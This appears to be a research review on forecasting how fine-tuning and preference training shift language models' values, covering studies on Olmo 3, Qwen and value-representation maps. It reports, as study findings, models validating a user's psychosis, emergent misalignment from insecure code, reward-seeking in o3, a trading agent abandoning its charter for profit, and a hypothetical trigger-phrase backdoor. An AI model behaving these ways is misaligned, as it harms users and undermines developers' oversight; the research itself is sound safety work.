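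Post-trained models may predict people worse partly because their answers vary less, but Binz and colleagues found that this doesn't fully explain the gap, which was largest in reasoning and language tasks. People make systematic mistakes in reasoning, and developers train models to avoid them. A model that stops misjudging odds thinks less like a person, but its values haven't necessarily become less human. Post-training can also improve these predictions. Centaur, which was trained on human choices, predicted people better than its base model even on new tasks, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

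In Murthy and colleagues' comparison of commercial models, reasoning versions put more weight on appearing informative and less on appearing kind than versions without reasoning did, by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some of the comparisons were between different models altogether, so reinforcement learning may not have caused the difference.

No one has therefore proven that human-like character weakens as reinforcement learning increases. Researchers could test this by measuring reward-seeking, fit to human choices and the activity of known persona directions across a series of model versions like those of o3. If only reward-seeking changed, reinforcement learning would probably be adding a disposition to a largely intact character. If the persona directions also stopped predicting what the model does, reinforcement learning would be replacing the character itself.

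## How well a model's values can be predicted before training

Developers usually find out how training has changed a model's values by testing the finished model. If they could predict the change from the data, they could fix a dataset before paying for the training run. Accurate predictions would also suggest that researchers understand why models acquire the values they do.

The methods below start from an existing model and predict the effect of further training. They can't predict what an untrained network would learn from trillions of tokens of web text, because they rely on the model's representations of values, which an untrained network doesn't have.

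### Predicting a change and tracing it afterwards

In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) define the task as estimating how much each value on a list would rise or fall if a given model were trained on a given dataset. To check the forecast, they train the model, measure its values again and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

Data attribution works backwards from something a trained model did, scoring every training example by how much it contributed. Sun and colleagues found, for example, that Olmo 3 had learned during preference training to validate a user's psychosis. In the preference pair with the highest score, the preferred response went along with a user and the rejected one refused, which seems to explain the behaviour. But in the pair with the lowest score, the preferred response was a refusal. Attribution doesn't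 explain why the first pair had more effect than the second, and some pair would have had the highest score whatever the model had done.

Attribution is still useful, since developers can remove the highest-scoring examples and train again. It is also easier than prediction, because someone has already noticed the behaviour that needs explaining. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) makes predictions before training, but Sun and colleagues point out that one has to know what to test for. For example, to check whether a dataset would make a model prefer a certain animal, one adds the dataset's representation to the model's activity and asks the model for its favourite animal. The right question may not be obvious, since few people who read a list of archaic bird names would think to ask how many states the US has.

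A more open-ended approach is to have another language model make the forecast. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), a language model is given only a dataset and has to list the most likely changes in the behaviour of a model fine-tuned on it, including on unrelated requests. Sun and colleagues chose the narrower task of forecasting which values on a fixed list would rise most and which would fall most.

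### How Olmo 3's values changed

To measure values, Sun and colleagues used an existing test with 43,960 requests that covers 265 values. The answer to each request can favour either of two values. For each request, Claude Opus 4 had written 14 example answers, ranging from strongly opposing to strongly favouring each value. Another language model compared Olmo's answer with these examples to judge which of the two values it favoured more.

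A Bradley–Terry model turns the results of such contests into a ranking. It gives each value i a score sᵢ, and the chance that value i beats value j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains the formula developers use to turn comparisons between answers into a reward model's scores. Under this formula, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and an answer that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

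A single ranking of values describes some models much better than others. In *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) fitted such rankings to several models and used them to predict the winners of held-out contests between values. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4% of the time for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model's choices depend on much more than a fixed order of values, even a perfect forecast of that order would be little help in predicting what it will do.

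Sun and colleagues ranked the values of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each stage of training. The base model ranked safety-related values low, presumably because it simply continued harmful requests. Training on example answers, some written for safety, raised values such as responsiveness to trauma and suitability for the user's age. Preference training then lowered these values and raised others, such as luxury and sexual freedom. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking least. The researchers suggest this is because it rewarded only answers a program could check.

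*Value Drifts* found mostly small shifts from preference training. The two results don't contradict each other, because *Value Drifts* used different preference data and measured stances on topics such as immigration. Olmo's developers selected their preference data carefully and probably didn't want a less cautious model, so a forecast would have been useful.

### Turning a dataset into a forecast

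Sun and colleagues' method compares the direction in which a dataset pushes the model with the direction that represents each value. For preference data, they take the difference between the model's activity on the preferred and rejected answers in each pair, then average it over the dataset. For datasets of example answers, they subtract the model's activity on its own answer from its activity on the example. They obtain each value's direction from the test's example answers. The forecast for a value is the inner product of the dataset's average direction and the value's direction.

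Suppose a model's activity had only two numbers and a dataset's average direction was (2, −1). The value directions here are invented:

| Value | Direction | Inner product with (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Playfulness | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Precision | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Caution | (−1, 1) | −3 |

The method predicts only the order of the changes. Playfulness should rise most, or fall least, and caution should come last. Precision's negative number doesn't necessarily mean that precision will fall. All the value directions may share a component unrelated to any particular value, such as one for well-written answers, and this would shift all three numbers.

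The researchers also tried representing the data with gradients, which show how the training loss would push the model's activity, and with a separate text-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers based on its meaning and doesn't involve Olmo. Activity gave the most consistent results and worked best for preference data, but text embeddings did better for example answers. For a dataset of buggy code, text embeddings failed to predict the drop in some safety-related values, while activity predicted the changes moderately well. Nothing in the text of a coding exercise is about safety, so predicting the drop requires information about what the model associates with bad code. A language model that reads the dataset might do better than text embeddings here, but mainly because researchers have published much about emergent misalignment.

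In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a workshop abstract, the same three researchers report a rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes during Olmo's preference training. In their longer post, they call the results "somewhat inconclusive". The two accounts differ mainly because the post covers many more models and datasets. Most of the correlations were positive, but the method failed for several of Olmo's training runs.

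In one case, the method wrongly predicted that training on a preference dataset meant to teach harmlessness would make Olmo safer. The dataset's preferred answers were safer than its rejected ones, but even the preferred answers were much less safe than those Olmo would have given on its own, so training made it less safe. Comparing only the two answers in each pair does not reveal this.

### One change that moves many values

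The correlation of 0.741 is also less impressive than it looks. For some values in the test, refusing is the strongest way to express the value. For example, a model can show respect for intellectual property by declining to copy a book. If a model starts to refuse less, all of these values fall together, so a single change in the model changes the ranking a lot.

Suppose there are ten values, and five of them fall because the model refuses less. A forecast that correctly ranks these five below the others, but orders the values within each group at random, has an average rank correlation of 0.76. With hundreds of values split in half, the average would be 0.75. A correlation of 0.741 could therefore come from predicting only that the model will refuse less.

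According to the abstract, this is probably what happened. Most of the change during preference training came from Olmo becoming less likely to refuse, and the method likely detected that. Other models have the same problem. The value rankings of Claude models correlate strongly with how often each value calls for a refusal, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 correlate strongly in the opposite direction. Much of the apparent difference in values between these models may be a difference in how readily they refuse.

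To reduce the problem, Sun and colleagues built a second test from requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't refuse, with example answers that contain no refusals. The changes in values were still related to refusal, though less strongly. This suggests that safety-related values move together for reasons beyond the wording of the first test. Among the main differences between the value directions, the researchers found one that separates safe from unsafe values and another that separates emotion from logic.

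The forecasts do contain some information beyond refusal. In some cases they were more accurate than a ranking of the values by how often each one calls for refusing. They also predict whether a model will refuse more or less, which the ranking can't do. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether a dataset will make a model less cautious, but probably not for one who wants to know whether it will make the model less honest.

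### Training on one value at a time

Ordinary datasets train many values at once, which makes it hard to see how one value affects another. To avoid this, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, started with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding a preachy tone. For 49 of these, they fine-tuned four base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families on each value separately, once with example answers and once with direct preference optimisation. They then tested every model on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict.

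If a model's score on some value is a before training and a′ afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1, the effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

G is 0.5 when a score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, because the rise closes half of the remaining gap to 1. G is −0.5 when a score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, because it loses half of its starting amount. For the value a model was trained on, G averaged 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the base model and the method. The effects on the other values are difficult to predict.

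Liu and colleagues tested whether values with similar representations affect each other more. When they used a text-embedding model to compare the values' written descriptions, the rank correlation between similarity and effect was only 0.05. When they compared directions in the model's activity, derived from answers that follow or violate each value, the correlation was 0.45 with the best methods.

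A method that predicts the effects of training from similarity can reach a correlation of at most about 0.89, because a similarity measure gives the same number in both directions even when the effects differ. For example, training a model to disagree with experts might make it much more willing to disagree with a crowd, while training it to disagree with crowds might have a smaller effect on how it treats experts. A correlation of 0.45 is about half of the maximum and leaves most of the variation unexplained.

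Much of the improvement over descriptions comes from having examples. The same kind of text embedding predicted much better when applied to answers that follow or violate a value than when applied to descriptions, though still worse than activity. Using the preference pairs from training instead of general examples helped little, if at all. The forecast therefore seems to depend more on what a value looks like in practice than on the details of the dataset.

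### Reading a list of values

The correlation of 0.05 suggests that similar descriptions barely help predict which values a model will learn together. For example, an assistant trained to give honest feedback on a bad poem may not learn to admit its own mistakes, though we might expect both from an honest person. Companies publish long lists of the values they want their models to have, but a model trained on one of these values may not behave as a person with that value would.

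People might predict the effects better than the text-embedding model does. The model measures only whether two descriptions have similar meanings, whereas a person can also think about what sort of character would hold a value. Liu and colleagues mention a study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Descriptions of warmth and of believing in conspiracies have little in common, but someone with a very agreeable friend might have predicted this result. Researchers could test human intuition by asking people to predict the effects in Liu and colleagues' experiment and comparing their accuracy with the 0.45 from activity.

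The representations can also help predict how firmly a model holds to a set of values. Liu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of 64 sets of six values. They then placed an answer that violated one of the values in the conversation, as if the model had written it, and had the user reply "Tell me more". Models whose six values had more similar directions were more likely to return to their values (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the written descriptions didn't reliably predict this (0.12). The researchers deliberately included sets with unusually high or low similarity, so the relationship would probably be weaker among randomly chosen sets. Still, the result suggests that some sets of values are easier for a model to keep than others, and that developers can't tell which by reading them.

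### A shared map of values

The similarities between all 66 values form a kind of map, with related values close together. Liu and colleagues computed this map for eight versions of their models, and the average rank correlation between versions was 0.84. With a different list of 266 values, the correlation between an Olmo and a Qwen model was still 0.82.

This is good evidence that models from two developers represent the relations between values in similar ways, but it doesn't show that the models have the same values. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the map with a human one, so we can't tell whether people would arrange the values the same way. The models may agree because they learned from overlapping human text, or because they all responded to the same instructions for following or violating each value. As with other comparisons of representations, it would help to know how well untrained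 networks agree when they process the same answers.

Two models can have nearly the same map of values and still group the values differently. Liu and colleagues divided the 266 values into four clusters, which they call attunement (emotional support and healthy relationships), rigour, stewardship (the welfare of society and third parties) and integrity. Values in the same cluster had more similar effects in training than values grouped by two earlier methods, which relied on descriptions or on theories of human values. But when the researchers made four clusters from the Qwen model's map, the two groupings agreed only weakly, scoring 0.24 on a scale where chance gives 0 and identical groupings give 1. The clusters are useful as a rough guide, but we shouldn't treat them as natural divisions among values.

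The effects of training were also similar across models. When two models were trained with the same method, their full tables of effects correlated at 0.87 to 0.94. When the methods differed, the correlation was only 0.58 to 0.69, even for the same base model. So whether a value spread to others depended more on how the researchers taught it than on which model they taught. However, the two methods also used different data, since the preference pairs came from existing collections and a Qwen model wrote the example answers. The difference in effects could therefore come from the method or the data.

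The effects in the small Olmo model predicted those in the large one far better (0.93 for preference training) than any measure of similarity did. Instead of forecasting from representations, a developer could therefore train a small model first and measure the effects. This still requires training, but it takes much less compute than training the large model. It could miss effects that appear mainly in very large models, as emergent misalignment from insecure code did in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments.

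### Predicting which questions go wrong

A forecast can also cover particular questions. After fine-tuning on bad examples, a model answers some questions harmfully and others well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model's state before fine-tuning already contains signs of this pattern. They recorded the activity of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on up to 1,414 questions before the models were trained on risky financial advice or insecure code. They then fitted a linear formula to predict how harmless the later answers would be, and tested it on held-out questions.

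The formula explained about 20% to 50% of the variance between questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, its typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 points for always guessing the average. It worked about as well with activity from the base model as from the assistant, so the information was already available before post-training.

This result concerns which questions the model answers badly, not how misaligned it becomes overall. It also isn't a forecast in Sun and colleagues' sense, because Zhang and colleagues needed scores from the fine-tuned model to fit their formula. The distance measure of Li, Dai and colleagues, which compares each prompt with the training examples, doesn't need such scores. Part of the success may come from the topics of the questions. A model trained on risky financial advice is likely to give bad answers about investments, and one can predict that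 without examining its internal activity.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the model's earlier state can't be the whole explanation. If it were, every bad dataset would worsen the answers to the same questions, but the pattern differed between datasets. The model's answers to other questions also tended to be more harmful when it had learned the bad examples better, as measured by lower loss on the training data.

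### Size, rare behaviour and new situations

The evidence so far suggests that researchers can often predict the direction of a broad change, such as whether a model will become more or less cautious, and roughly which values will change together. They are much worse at predicting the size of the change.

Sun and colleagues trained Olmo on 16,000 preference pairs, and then trained another copy on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The swap exactly reversed the average direction of the data, but the swapped pairs, which favoured more caution, changed the model's values more than the original pairs did. Olmo had already learned to be cautious from its example answers, and it was easier to strengthen this caution than to undo it. The method also failed to predict how badly misaligned the Llama models would become after training on harmful advice.

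Baines and colleagues' trading game is a similar case. Only 2% of the examples favoured profit over the charter, so an average over the whole dataset would probably have pointed weakly towards profit. Few people would have guessed that those examples were enough to make the model mostly abandon the charter.

Averages are even less useful for predicting rare behaviour. Sun and colleagues found that 1% of a dataset gave nearly the same forecast as the whole, which suggests that the values they measured were spread throughout the data. But a sample that small can miss a behaviour that depends on a few examples. If 50 examples out of 100,000 teach a model to give harmful advice whenever a certain phrase appears, a 1% sample has about a 60% chance of missing all 50. Even in the full dataset, those examples would hardly affect the average. A test of the finished model would also miss the behaviour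 unless it included the phrase.

Forecasts for new situations are difficult because researchers can only check them against the tests they have. Both value studies used short conversations, so they don't show whether the same forecasts would hold for an agent that works alone for hours. Liu and colleagues also had to leave out some of the most important values. They started with 211 principles from Anthropic's constitution and kept a principle only if people could recognise it in a single exchange and a model would write examples of its opposite. Models mostly refused to write examples of an AI system that threatens humanity, so the forecasts don't cover that behaviour.

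Reinforcement learning poses a more basic problem, because there is no finished dataset to examine beforehand. The model writes its own attempts during training, and which of them earn a reward depends on what it has learned so far. A developer could read every programming task in advance and still not know which tricks the model would discover. The growth of reward-seeking in o3 came from this kind of training, so a method that only averages over existing examples would have had no such examples to use before training began.
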